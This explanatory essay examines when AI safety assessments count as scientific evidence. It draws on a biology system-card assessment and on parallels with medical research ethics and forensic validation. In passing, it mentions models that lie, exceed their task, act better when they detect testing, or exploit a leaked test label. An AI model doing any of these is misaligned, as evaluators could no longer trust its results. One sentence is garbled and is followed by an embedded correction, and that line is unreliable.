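# When an AI safety assessment counts as scientific evidence

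## What an AI safety assessment is and why its status is disputed

An AI safety assessment is a set of tests and reviews meant to find out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. The systems assessed are mostly large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that develop these models do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026. Some outside organisations also test the models, usually by agreement with the developer, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The findings inform decisions about whether to release a model, who gets access to it, and which safeguards must be in place first.

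A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as break into a hardened web browser or work out why a virology experiment failed. Other tests look at what a model tends to do, such as lying or going beyond its task, and some reviewers examine the developer's safety procedures rather than the model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills might make the model decline certain requests from the public, while one that finds bad behaviour might disclose it or postpone the release.

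Almost none of these tests measure harm directly. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody carries out a biological attack to learn whether a model would help with one. Testers instead use proxies, either checking whether the model gives accurate information or running an "uplift study", which compares how people do at a task with and without the model. These two kinds of test can give different results. In one uplift study that CSET cites, a January 2024 RAND exercise on planning biological attacks, differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

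### One assessment from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, together with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long account of its tests and safeguards. The biology section is worth following closely because it gives numbers at nearly every step.

An AI safety assessment starts with a danger threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A model is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. Nobody can safely test either of those directly, so OpenAI works from the hypothesis that novices are held back today by a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people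 learn only by doing a procedure themselves). It therefore uses four written tests of laboratory know-how, in addition to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful output), outside testing and earlier uplift studies in real laboratories. If the hypothesis is wrong, OpenAI can learn rather little about novices from good scores on the four tests.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI tried several methods and describes the results as a lower bound, since someone with better prompts, more time or further training might get more out of the model. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, so it reports each score twice, once as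 measured and once with every refusal counted as a success, which may credit Astra with answers it didn't have.

OpenAI scored the runs by comparing them with human experts. For three of the tests it set the threshold at roughly the 80th percentile of expert performance, and for the tacit-knowledge test it used the experts' consensus answers.

| Test | Content | Experts | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
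|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, some with images | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on errors planted in published protocols | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 protocols not available online | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

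Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on the scoring rule. Its raw score is well below the threshold, but counting refusals in its favour puts it above. The expert panels are also small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on how the best two or three did that day.

Someone then has to judge what the results mean. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated, meaning that recent models do so well on them that the scores are no longer informative. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change its mind. This is a sensible decision about how to handle the model under uncertainty, but it is a weaker claim than "Astra can help a novice make a weapon".

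OpenAI reached the opposite judgement about the Critical level, and precaution does less to justify it. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, three of them new and built on unpublished data, in which the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra crossed the threshold on none of them, so OpenAI decided it need not treat the model as Critical. For each of the three new tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult", and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts (plus, in one case, a statistical baseline). On one of them, predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein, the threshold is an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60% of the variation in the measurements. Astra reached 0.40. A different panel might have chosen another threshold, and nobody has yet shown what a model at 0.60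 could do that a model at 0.40 could not.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own tests before the release. It measured a score of 57.8% on VCT, its virology test, excluding refused questions. There are now three figures for much the same skill, each based on a different way of handling refusals.

Finally, OpenAI published the system card, which it has kept revising. On 9 September it added more about the limits of its alignment tests, which concern how the model tends to behave. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration. Anyone who quotes a system card should probably give the date of the version they read.

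A judgement like this can directly affect a release, as it did in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in that field. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first.

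### Four kinds of document

A system card is a document that the developer publishes with a launch. It covers dozens of tests and gives the developer's reasons for thinking the launch acceptable. The Astra card is detailed compared with other system cards. NPR found that developers sometimes give few details about how they reached their results, and Conrad Stosz of the AI research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

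A third-party report comes from an evaluator outside the developer. OpenAI divides such work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks. Some evaluators review a developer's evidence instead of running new tests on the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the nonprofit METR has reviewed several of the risk reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, writes about its own models. Evaluators who publish in their own name can include details that a developer's summary omits. Several follow a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they disclose their working conditions. According to SecureBio's disclosure on Astra, which NPR reported, OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business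 days or more. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings gives the scores but not the number of testing days.

Government institutes also write reports, though their findings can reach the public in another organization's document. A section of OpenAI's system card reports the UK AI Security Institute's results on Astra and their limits. The institute had little time, could not complete its agentic tests (in which a model works through many steps with tools), and warned that one of its estimates might be too high because the test material could have been in the model's training data. More generally, the institute has written that the science is too new for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

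A research paper, by contrast, sets out a general question and a method in enough detail for strangers to check, and its claims cover more than one model on one date. Applied work depends on such papers more than it may seem. The 31% line for Astra's virology test comes from a SecureBio preprint on how 36 virologists did on the questions, so a research result about people was used as the standard for deciding whether to launch a model.

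### Applied evaluation and scientific evidence

How people use the results matters more than the documents. *Applied evaluation* assesses a particular system to inform a particular decision or client. *Scientific evidence* consists of findings that people use to support a claim about more than the single case, and it comes from a method that others can inspect, repeat and criticise.

OpenAI's biology assessment of Astra is applied evaluation. It concerns one model, one launch and one company's rules, and the conclusion "treat this model as High" requires nothing broader. To support the general claim that models scoring below the expert line on these four tests cannot help a novice build a pathogen, researchers would need studies across several models that connect test scores with what novices can do in a laboratory.

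The distinction between applied work and research concerns what a result may be used to support, not which kind of work is better. Applied work can be excellent. On an older protein test, OpenAI gave its models five candidate molecules without revealing how many of them bound to the target. Its staff read the transcripts and discovered that some interim versions of the model had worked out the answer (exactly one) from a label in the test software that contained the words "single_true". They reported the flaw and retired the test. Research can also be poor, and careless research supports little. Perez and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that common practice in the published literature on language models had overstated the models' abilities, because researchers used extra data to choose the worked examples in their prompts.

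An evaluator's employer does not determine whether an assessment is meant to inform a decision or to advance scientific understanding. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and sorted the people who evaluate AI into researchers, deployers and regulators according to what they want to know. It counts company staff who work for scientific understanding as researchers. The survey also shows why the two purposes are easily confused. Its definition of AI evaluation includes the aim of informing decisions, and it finds that work on dangerous capabilities seeks both assurance about a system and an understanding of why it misbehaves.

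The dispute is mostly about how far a result applies beyond the test that produced it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because each layer adds variation to the final result. Some models also detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Stosz still considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

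These positions are compatible, I-beam and all the weight resting on the direction of the finding.

[Correction: please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, beginning "These positions are compatible"; it came out garbled. The text continues here.]

A model that succeeds at a task in a test has shown that it can do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have succeeded. OpenAI reported, for example, that Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws during a test, which showed that it was able to. Burden and colleagues make the same point about safety testing generally, where failing to find a flaw does not show that a system is safe. Anthropic conceded in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a post that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

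### What rests on the results

Developers' frameworks tie safeguards and release decisions to these judgements, and legislators have begun to base legal duties on them. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is subject to extra duties if a technical evaluation shows that it has "high impact capabilities". One of these, in Article 55, is to perform further evaluations to identify and reduce systemic risks. According to NPR, no law required third-party testing as of September 2026, though CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

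A test that misses a dangerous capability may allow a model to be released without the safeguards it needs, and a false alarm can keep a useful product off the market. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) raised the second possibility. A developer that stands to lose a lot of money might challenge a decision to block its product in court, and the evaluation would have to withstand that challenge.

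### The calls for a science of evaluation

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described evaluations in January 2024 as "much more an art than a science". It cited a finding that small changes in prompt formatting could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The prompting technique could also change how models ranked, with Google's Gemini Ultra beating OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known exam under one technique and losing to it under another. Apollo compared the field to aviation in its first decades and wanted evaluators to eventually be able to state what a test measures, how much of a model's possible input it covers, and how likely a bad outcome is.

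A year later, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that to become a science, the field would need theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalise beyond the test, and continual refinement of both. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, found that many safety questions had no valid and reliable evaluation yet. The Astra assessment does fairly well on refinement, since OpenAI retires weak tests and explains why, but the link from test scores to real-world harm remains mostly a hypothesis.

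Older professions have had to decide which of their findings can be relied on beyond the case at hand, and they offer six criteria. In medicine, the first criterion is the purpose of the work, which the Belmont Report of 1979 used to distinguish research from treatment. Forensic scientists and testing laboratories rely on method validation, which means showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure and how often it is wrong. Many fields also consider the independence of the tester, the reproducibility of the result and the rules of publication. Financial audit adds standards for what an auditor's formal conclusion certifies.

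## Purpose: how medicine and programme evaluation separate practice from research

Medicine separates practice from research by the purpose of the work. The best-known statement of this rule takes up four paragraphs of *The Belmont Report*, which the US health department published in April 1979. The report came from a National Commission that Congress created in 1974, partly to settle where research on people ends and routine medical practice begins.

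The Commission used "practice" mostly to mean treatment "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" and reasonably likely to succeed. It used "research" to mean an activity that tests a hypothesis, allows conclusions and so contributes to generalisable knowledge, such as a theory or a statement of how two things are related. A doctor who orders a blood test for one patient learns only about that patient. If she orders the same test for 500 patients to find out whether it predicts strokes, she is doing research.

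When a surgeon tries an untested technique, people may call the operation experimental, but the Commission did not count it as research just because it departed from standard practice. The Commission did want formal research on radically new procedures to begin early, to determine whether they were safe and effective.

US regulations still use the Commission's key phrase. The Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (text reproduced by Michigan State University). The same sentence lists testing and evaluation among the activities that can qualify, so a project called an evaluation can still be research. The current version also lists activities that do not count as research, including journalism and public health surveillance, according to UT Tyler's *Key Definitions*.

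### Why the Commission drew the line

The Commission was trying to close a loophole. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, used its drafts and transcripts to trace the question to 1973 Senate hearings chaired by Edward Kennedy. One witness, Jay Katz, warned of a growing tendency to label studies as therapy, because the existing guidelines did not cover therapy. The Commission responded with a broad rule that any activity with an element of research should go through ethical review.

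The commissioners did not conclude that research was riskier than ordinary treatment. Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the staff, suspected Congress had assumed it was, and he thought some innovative therapies might be more dangerous than a well-designed study. The commissioners were also alarmed at how much everyday care relied on treatments that nobody had properly validated. But they had no authority over medical practice, and one of them, Robert Cooke, believed Congress would never have passed a law giving it to them.

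In 1975 Robert Levine, a consultant, told the Commission that nobody could describe research and practice as two mutually exclusive sets of activities. By February 1976 the commissioners had decided that they could. Levine's first definition of research relied on the aim of gaining new knowledge, which also fitted a doctor making a diagnosis, so the commissioners introduced the words "generalizable knowledge". Beauchamp and Saghai found no careful analysis of that phrase in the Commission's deliberations, the regulations or the bioethics literature up to the time they wrote. Practice was harder to define, because vaccination and blood donation partly benefit other people. The commissioners dealt with this late in the drafting by adding "for the most part" to the definition.

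The Belmont Report's distinction between practice and research determines who must review a project before it starts, not how strong its evidence is. In medicine, it makes sense to treat a doubtful case as research, because wrongly calling something research adds paperwork, while wrongly calling it practice may leave a patient unprotected. Anyone who uses the distinction to judge what an AI assessment can support should probably reverse that default and treat a doubtful case as applied evaluation until someone shows otherwise. Here, wrongly calling something research is the more harmful mistake. If a launch assessment counted as science because it had some element of research in it, a developer could cite it for claims that nobody designed it to support.

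The Commission's advice on new procedures needs less adjustment. OpenAI used three new tests of biological design when it decided that GPT-6 Astra was below the company's Critical level. On the Commission's reasoning, it is acceptable to use new tests for a decision, but somebody should then study whether the tests work.

### The Health Research Authority's table

The UK's Health Research Authority, which helps regulate health research and runs the ethics review service, publishes a table that hospital managers can use to apply this distinction to projects. The version in Health Research Authority (2017) has the following three columns, plus a fourth for usual practice in public health.

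| Question | Research | Service evaluation | Clinical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the project for? | Generalisable or transferable new knowledge | Defining or judging current care | Information to help deliver the best care |
| What does it try to answer? | A hypothesis or a research question | What standard does this service achieve? | Does this service reach a predetermined standard? |
| Which treatments does it involve? | May compare treatments, particularly new ones | Only those already in use | Only those already in use |
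| Where do the data come from? | Usually collected in addition to routine care | Usually existing data, sometimes interviews or questionnaires | Usually existing data, sometimes a simple interview or questionnaire |
| Who chooses the treatment? | The study design may assign it | The professional and the patient, beforehand | The professional and the patient, beforehand |
| Is there randomisation? | Possibly | No | No |
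| Does it need ethics committee review? | Normally | No | No |

If the manager of a back pain clinic wants to know how many patients are back at work after three months, that is a service evaluation. If she wants to know whether the clinic meets a target of 70%, that is an audit. A study of whether one exercise programme works better than another for people with back pain is research, and it may need to assign patients to programmes they wouldn't have chosen. This is why the rows on treatment and randomisation matter so much to an ethics committee.

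The row on standards also helps classify AI assessments. OpenAI compared Astra's biology scores with thresholds, so that part of its work resembles a clinical audit, although OpenAI set the thresholds itself. SecureBio's score on its virology test, taken alone, is closer to service evaluation because it has no pass mark. Neither assessment needs to establish anything about other models.

The notes under the table explain that "generalisable" requires an *attempt* to reach findings that apply in other settings, using methods chosen for that purpose. It may become clear only afterwards whether the findings do apply. A badly designed project is still subject to the rules on research, so being in the research column doesn't show that a study is good.

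In the Health Research Authority's *Is my project research?* (2025), the authority's director of approvals, Janet Messer, calls service evaluation perhaps the best example of an activity that looks like research but isn't, and says that sending every service evaluation to an ethics committee would be a poor use of everyone's time. That is a good administrative reason for the table's distinction, but it has no bearing on whether to believe an evaluation's results.

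### A service evaluation with 17,965 women

A recent breast screening project shows how poor a guide a project's label can be to the evidence it produces. In England, a screening letter either gives a woman an appointment (a timed appointment) or asks her to book one (an open invitation), and women who don't attend get a second letter of either kind. In *The effect of different combinations of open invitations and timed appointments*, Li, Brentnall and colleagues (2026) compared the four possible combinations among 17,965 women at seven screening services. Odd and even digits in the women's identification numbers determined which letters they got. The analysts did not know which group was which until they had completed their statistical plan. Within 90 days, 49.1% of women assigned two open invitations had attended, compared with 67.9% of those assigned two timed appointments.

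This has most of what a reader would expect of a trial. The team chose the seven services to cover different kinds of area and population, concluded that timed appointments increase attendance without limiting that claim to those services, and published in a journal. But officially the project isn't research. NHS England, which runs the screening programme, commissioned it to improve its own service, and both kinds of letter were already in standard use. Li and colleagues also relied on a later version of the table, from October 2022, which lets service evaluators randomise for sampling but not for treatment.

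The sampling argument seems strained, because the digits decided which letter each woman received. The 2017 version of the table has no randomisation in this column, and an older NHS leaflet, *Defining Research*, is blunter: "If randomisation is used, it is research."

How well the project shows whether timed appointments raise attendance depends on how the team assigned the letters, how many women it followed and how it analysed the results, whether or not the project counts as research. The label did affect the evidence in one way, however. Because the project was not classed as research, Li and colleagues did not enter it in a trials register, where outsiders could have checked the plan against the published analysis.

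### Programme evaluation

People who evaluate social programmes, such as job training or school reform, have argued about the same boundary for decades. Carol Weiss, author of the textbook *Evaluation* (2nd ed., 1998), held that evaluators use the methods of social research but differ from researchers in intent. She listed seven differences. Evaluators mean their findings to be used, take their questions from the programme, and judge whether it achieves what it should. They work where staff put serving clients ahead of the study, which leads to conflicts between the roles of evaluator and practitioner. Their reports often go unpublished, and their allegiance is divided between the organisation that pays for the study and the wider profession.

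OpenAI's biology assessment of Astra fits Weiss's description in its use, questions and judgement, but less well in its publication, since anyone can read the system card.

Evaluators disagree about whether use defines their work. Wanzer (2019), in *What is evaluation?*, recounts that Daniel Stufflebeam defined evaluation as providing useful information for judging decision alternatives. Michael Scriven thought this confused evaluation with its purpose. He defined evaluation as determining merit or worth, and said "what it is used for is another matter". By Scriven's definition, a study that finds a model dangerous is an evaluation even if nobody has a decision to make. The definition of applied evaluation used here is closer to Stufflebeam's, because knowing the decision or client gives readers some idea of how widely the result was meant to apply.

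Wanzer also surveyed the two professions. She invited 985 members of the American Evaluation Association and 1,563 members of a division of the American Educational Research Association, and recruited a few more people through social media. Of those invited, 732 (about 29%) took part, and 520 people in all completed the survey. Participants first described the difference between evaluation and research in their own words, then chose among five diagrams, and finally rated how much the two differ on 23 characteristics.

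| Relationship between the two | Evaluators | Researchers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 61.8% | 44.7% | 53% |
| Evaluation is part of research | 22.4% | 37.2% | 30% |
| They lie on a continuum | 10.2% | 12.0% | 11% |
| Research is part of evaluation | 4.7% | 2.6% | 4% |
| They do not differ | 0.8% | 3.4% | 2% |

Very few people in either group thought there was no difference between evaluation and research. More than half said the two differ greatly in purpose (55.2%), audience (52.7%) and dissemination (54.7%), and about half said the same about generalising the results. Only 24.6% saw a great difference in design. Linnell's *Evaluation is Not Applied Research* borrows the image of an hourglass to describe this pattern, in which the two differ widely at the start and end of a study but are similar in the middle.

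The survey measures opinion in one part of the field. Many participants worked in education, most of the people invited did not respond, and many who did wanted to answer "it depends". It can't show where the boundary ought to be. But if the hourglass is roughly right, reading the methods section of an AI assessment won't be enough to tell what kind of work it is, because the same benchmark and scoring script could serve either purpose.

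### Objections to sorting by intent

Intent is hard to verify, and people may have reasons to misdescribe it. The investigators Katz worried about had a reason to call their research "therapy", because that label let them avoid a review. AI developers are more likely to be tempted to call other work "research", because the word gives a capability evaluation some authority and, if there are no human participants, there is no ethics committee to avoid. The UK policy framework behind the Health Research Authority's table already includes an instruction not to present other activities as research.

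A partial reply is that a team's intent affects how it designs an assessment. Outsiders can check whether the team tested several models or only one, said which models and tasks its conclusion covers, and fixed the analysis beforehand. These checks are better than taking the team's word, but they would also classify the breast-screening project as research, contrary to its official label.

Projects can also have two aims at once, and the authorities disagree about how to handle them. The Belmont rule requires review of any project with an element of research. *Defining Research* relies on a judgement about the project's primary aim. *Development and implementation of digital solutions in healthcare* says that in Australia, quality assurance, audit and research lie on a spectrum under one ethical framework, and features such as a risk to privacy or the use of control groups trigger a review.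 Aims can also change. The Health Research Authority's *Understanding the difference between research and non-research activities*, part of its guidance for health services that adopt AI, warns that a project that starts as service evaluation may later become research.

For questions of evidence, it is easier to classify claims as practice or research than to classify whole projects. Suppose somebody collected the virology scores from twenty system cards to study how quickly models improve. Each score would still be an applied evaluation of one model. The claim about the trend would be a research claim, and its author would have to account for differences in the developers' prompts and in how they counted refusals.

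Publishing a project doesn't by itself make it research either. The University of Pennsylvania's *Quality / Performance Improvement FAQs* quotes the US office for research protections, which calls the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion" for deciding whether a quality improvement project involves research. Hospitals publish such projects because others may find them interesting. NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026) encourages this, provided that the publication makes clear what kind of project it was. Similarly, putting a system card online usefully lets others inspect it, but doesn't widen the question that the tests were designed to answer.

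### The learning health care critique

Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and colleagues made a more fundamental objection in a 2013 paper, *The Research-Treatment Distinction*. They examined the features commonly used to identify research, including the aim of generalisable knowledge, systematic investigation and extra risk to patients, and argued that none of them reliably separates research from care. They had in mind a "learning health care system", in which hospitals continually study the care they give and use the results to improve it, so that much of what they do is both care and learning.

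They also thought the distinction put protection in the wrong places. A study comparing two standard blood-pressure drugs may need a full review even though it adds little risk, while a doctor can give a patient a poorly tested treatment with no review. In a companion paper, the group proposed a single set of obligations for both care and learning, including a duty on health professionals and institutions to learn from the care they provide.

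Defenders reply that the distinction protects something real. Franklin Miller, a bioethicist, had argued in a 2006 essay that medical care aims at the good of the patient in the room, whereas a clinical trial aims at knowledge for future patients. Someone who mistakes a trial for personal care may agree to things she would otherwise refuse. Beauchamp and Saghai's history supports a narrower defence. The Commission never denied that research and practice could go on together, only that they were the same thing. (Beauchamp was also one of Kass and Faden's co-authors, and the history came out of a connected project.)

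Most of this dispute is about protecting patients, so it matters little when the subject of the test is a model, but the point about learning still applies. OpenAI's staff were doing routine applied work when they found that a label in their protein test gave away the answer, and any tester could learn from that. Findings like this would be easier to lose if developers treated applied evaluation as a lesser activity with no duty to learn. Kass and Faden's worry about untested treatments also applies to thresholds, which can guide release decisions for years without anyone studying whether they are in the right place.

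### Two METR documents

Two documents from the nonprofit METR are a good test of the table. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, proposed a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026 METR reported the time horizon of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

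Judged by its purpose, the paper is research. METR timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models released over several years on the same tasks, and drew a conclusion about how the abilities of leading models grow. It also offered a method that others could use and criticise. The 2026 report applies that method to one model, so it is closer to service evaluation.

The answer for the row on standards is also clear. A time horizon has no built-in pass mark, so the report describes the level the model achieves. If a regulator had set a limit of, say, 40 hours and wanted to know whether the model was under it, the same measurement, with the same tasks and scoring, would become an audit.

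The row on data is less helpful for telling the two documents apart. Hospital service evaluators mostly use existing records, but METR had to create its data by setting tasks for the models. By this criterion both documents look like research, and so would nearly every AI capability evaluation.

The rows on choosing treatments and randomisation don't apply to a model, because it isn't a patient and nobody is deciding how to treat it. They would apply to an uplift study, where the researchers decide who gets the model. For the 2025 paper, an ethics committee would have been concerned only with the people whose work METR timed.

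Even the purpose is less clear when METR adds a new model to its running chart of time horizons, because the same figure describes one model and extends a series that people use for general claims about AI progress. Public health surveillance may be the closest comparison. Officials who count flu cases every week collect and analyse data much as researchers do, but to follow a situation and decide whether to act. Their counts are comparable only while the case definition still identifies cases reliably. METR has described its June 2026 figures as not robust, and the fact that the original paper was research doesn't make them more reliable.

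## Method validation: how forensic science and testing laboratories earn trust in single results

A home pregnancy test indicates whether one woman is pregnant. She and her doctor can rely on this applied result because researchers have already tried the method on many women whose condition they could confirm in other ways, and counted the wrong answers. This is called method validation. After validation, a single result can be good evidence even though nobody set out to learn anything general from it.

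Forensic scientists used methods for a long time without validating them. Examiners compared fingerprints for more than a century before anyone properly measured how often they were wrong. DNA analysis made it possible to recheck old cases, and by 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States. Many of their convictions had relied partly on faulty forensic testimony. The FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its own examiners had found indistinguishable under a microscope. In 9 of 80 cases, the hairs came from different people.

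In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more science could do to ensure that forensic evidence is sound. PCAST answered in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which covers methods in which an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect and decides whether they came from the same source.

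### Two kinds of validity

PCAST separated the soundness of a method from its use in a particular case. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result), reproducible (different examiners agree) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. It need not be perfect. But PCAST argued that without an estimate of the method's accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has no value as proof, because nobody can tell how often samples from different sources would look just as similar.

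*Validity as applied* concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown, on samples with known answers, that she can use the method. She must also have used it properly this time, which outsiders can check only if they can see her procedures, results and laboratory notes. She should report the method's error rates, show that the validation studies used samples like the ones in the case, and claim no more than those studies support.

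A sound method can still go wrong in use. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. After looking at Mayfield's prints, the examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven points first marked on the Madrid print so that they fitted better. A correct result can also fail to reach the people who need it. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* describes Peter Dombrowski, who was convicted of armed robbery in 1985 even though a fingerprint report had excluded him as the source of prints on bottles the robber touched. His lawyer never asked the prosecution for the report.

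The same distinction works for AI assessments. For OpenAI's biology tests, the question about the foundation is whether a low score means that a model can't help a novice, and the question about application is whether OpenAI ran the tests properly on GPT-6 Astra. The misconfiguration that led the company to correct Astra's health scores was also a problem of application. Much of the detail in a system card, such as how the testers counted refusals, concerns application, so a reader could approve of all of that detail and still not know what the score means.

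Experience can't replace a validation study, because examiners rarely learn the right answer in real cases. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. The bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake, so the figure assumed that the bureau had discovered every mistake. A developer would be reasoning the same way if it argued that its tests must work because none of its models has caused a disaster.

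### How a black-box study works

A fingerprint examiner first decides whether a print from a crime scene, called a latent print, contains enough information to use. She then compares it with a print taken under controlled conditions and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* explains that she relies on expertise at each step, not a numerical standard. Researchers can't inspect that judgement directly, so they treat the examiner as a "black box" and measure how often her answers are right.

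PCAST's model example was a study that FBI scientists and collaborators published in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of fingerprints from known sources, 520 from the same source and 224 from different sources. To make the different-source pairs as hard to judge as those in real cases, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs without knowing the answers.

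The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different sources, or 1 in 604. They correctly identified 92.5% of the true matches. About seven months later, 75 of them judged some of the pairs again, and 85% to 90% of their conclusive answers stayed the same. The researchers also retested examiners on four of the pairs they had falsely matched, and none repeated the error.

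PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound, which is more cautious than 1 in 604 because it is roughly the highest error rate that still fits the data. The bound is easiest to calculate when a study finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The bound is 3% after 100 tests without an error and 26% after 10. Similarly, a safeguard that stops ten out of ten independent, representative attacks might still fail about one time in four.

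A method's error rate also depends on how inconclusive answers are counted. PCAST imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. False matches would make up 1% of all answers but 100% of the conclusive ones. PCAST preferred to count only conclusive answers, because those are the ones prosecutors usually bring to court.

These are the main results that PCAST reported, for comparisons where the samples came from different sources.

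| Study | False matches / conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 / 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 42 / 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | 2 / 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, partly open study | 4 / 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 / 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

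The firearms figures show how much a study's design can inflate examiners' apparent accuracy. In a closed-set study, examiners match fired bullets or cartridge cases to a small group of guns that always includes the right one, so they can get a perfect score by choosing the closest match each time. In the Ames study, 218 examiners each got 15 separate problems in which the right gun might be absent, and the false-match rate was more than 70 times higher than in closed-set studies.

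Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches in the Ames study. An average error rate may therefore be a poor guide to a particular examiner's accuracy, which is why PCAST wanted each examiner tested as well.

### How well the studies meet PCAST's own criteria

PCAST set demanding criteria for validation studies. A study should use many samples that resemble those in real cases, and neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with should know the answers. Researchers should fix the design and analysis in advance and make their data available. Those who run or oversee the study should have no stake in the outcome, and separate groups should reach similar conclusions.

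On this basis PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid, but warned that its error rate was probably much higher than jurors expected. It concluded that firearms comparison did not meet this standard, because only the Ames study had a suitable design.

PCAST's verdict on fingerprint analysis looks generous. The two studies it relied on gave estimates of the false-match rate that differ by a factor of 25. PCAST noted that 35 of the 42 false matches in the Miami-Dade study looked like clerical errors, but it rightly refused to remove them after the fact. Both studies also came from law-enforcement bodies that use fingerprint evidence, which seems to conflict with the rule that whoever runs a study should have no stake in its outcome. By contrast, the firearms study that PCAST found insufficient on its own came from an independent laboratory.

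Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, object that fingerprint examiners have no standard method, so their error rates describe a mixture of personal approaches and can't be attributed to any one of them. The paper contrasts this with eyewitness identification, where decades of experiments support the best procedures over the alternatives, even though about a third of real witnesses still pick someone the police know to be innocent under those procedures. A method can be well validated and still often give wrong answers, as long as people know how often and under what conditions. AI developers who each choose their own prompts and tools create the same problem as fingerprint examiners, because readers can't tie a score to a defined procedure.

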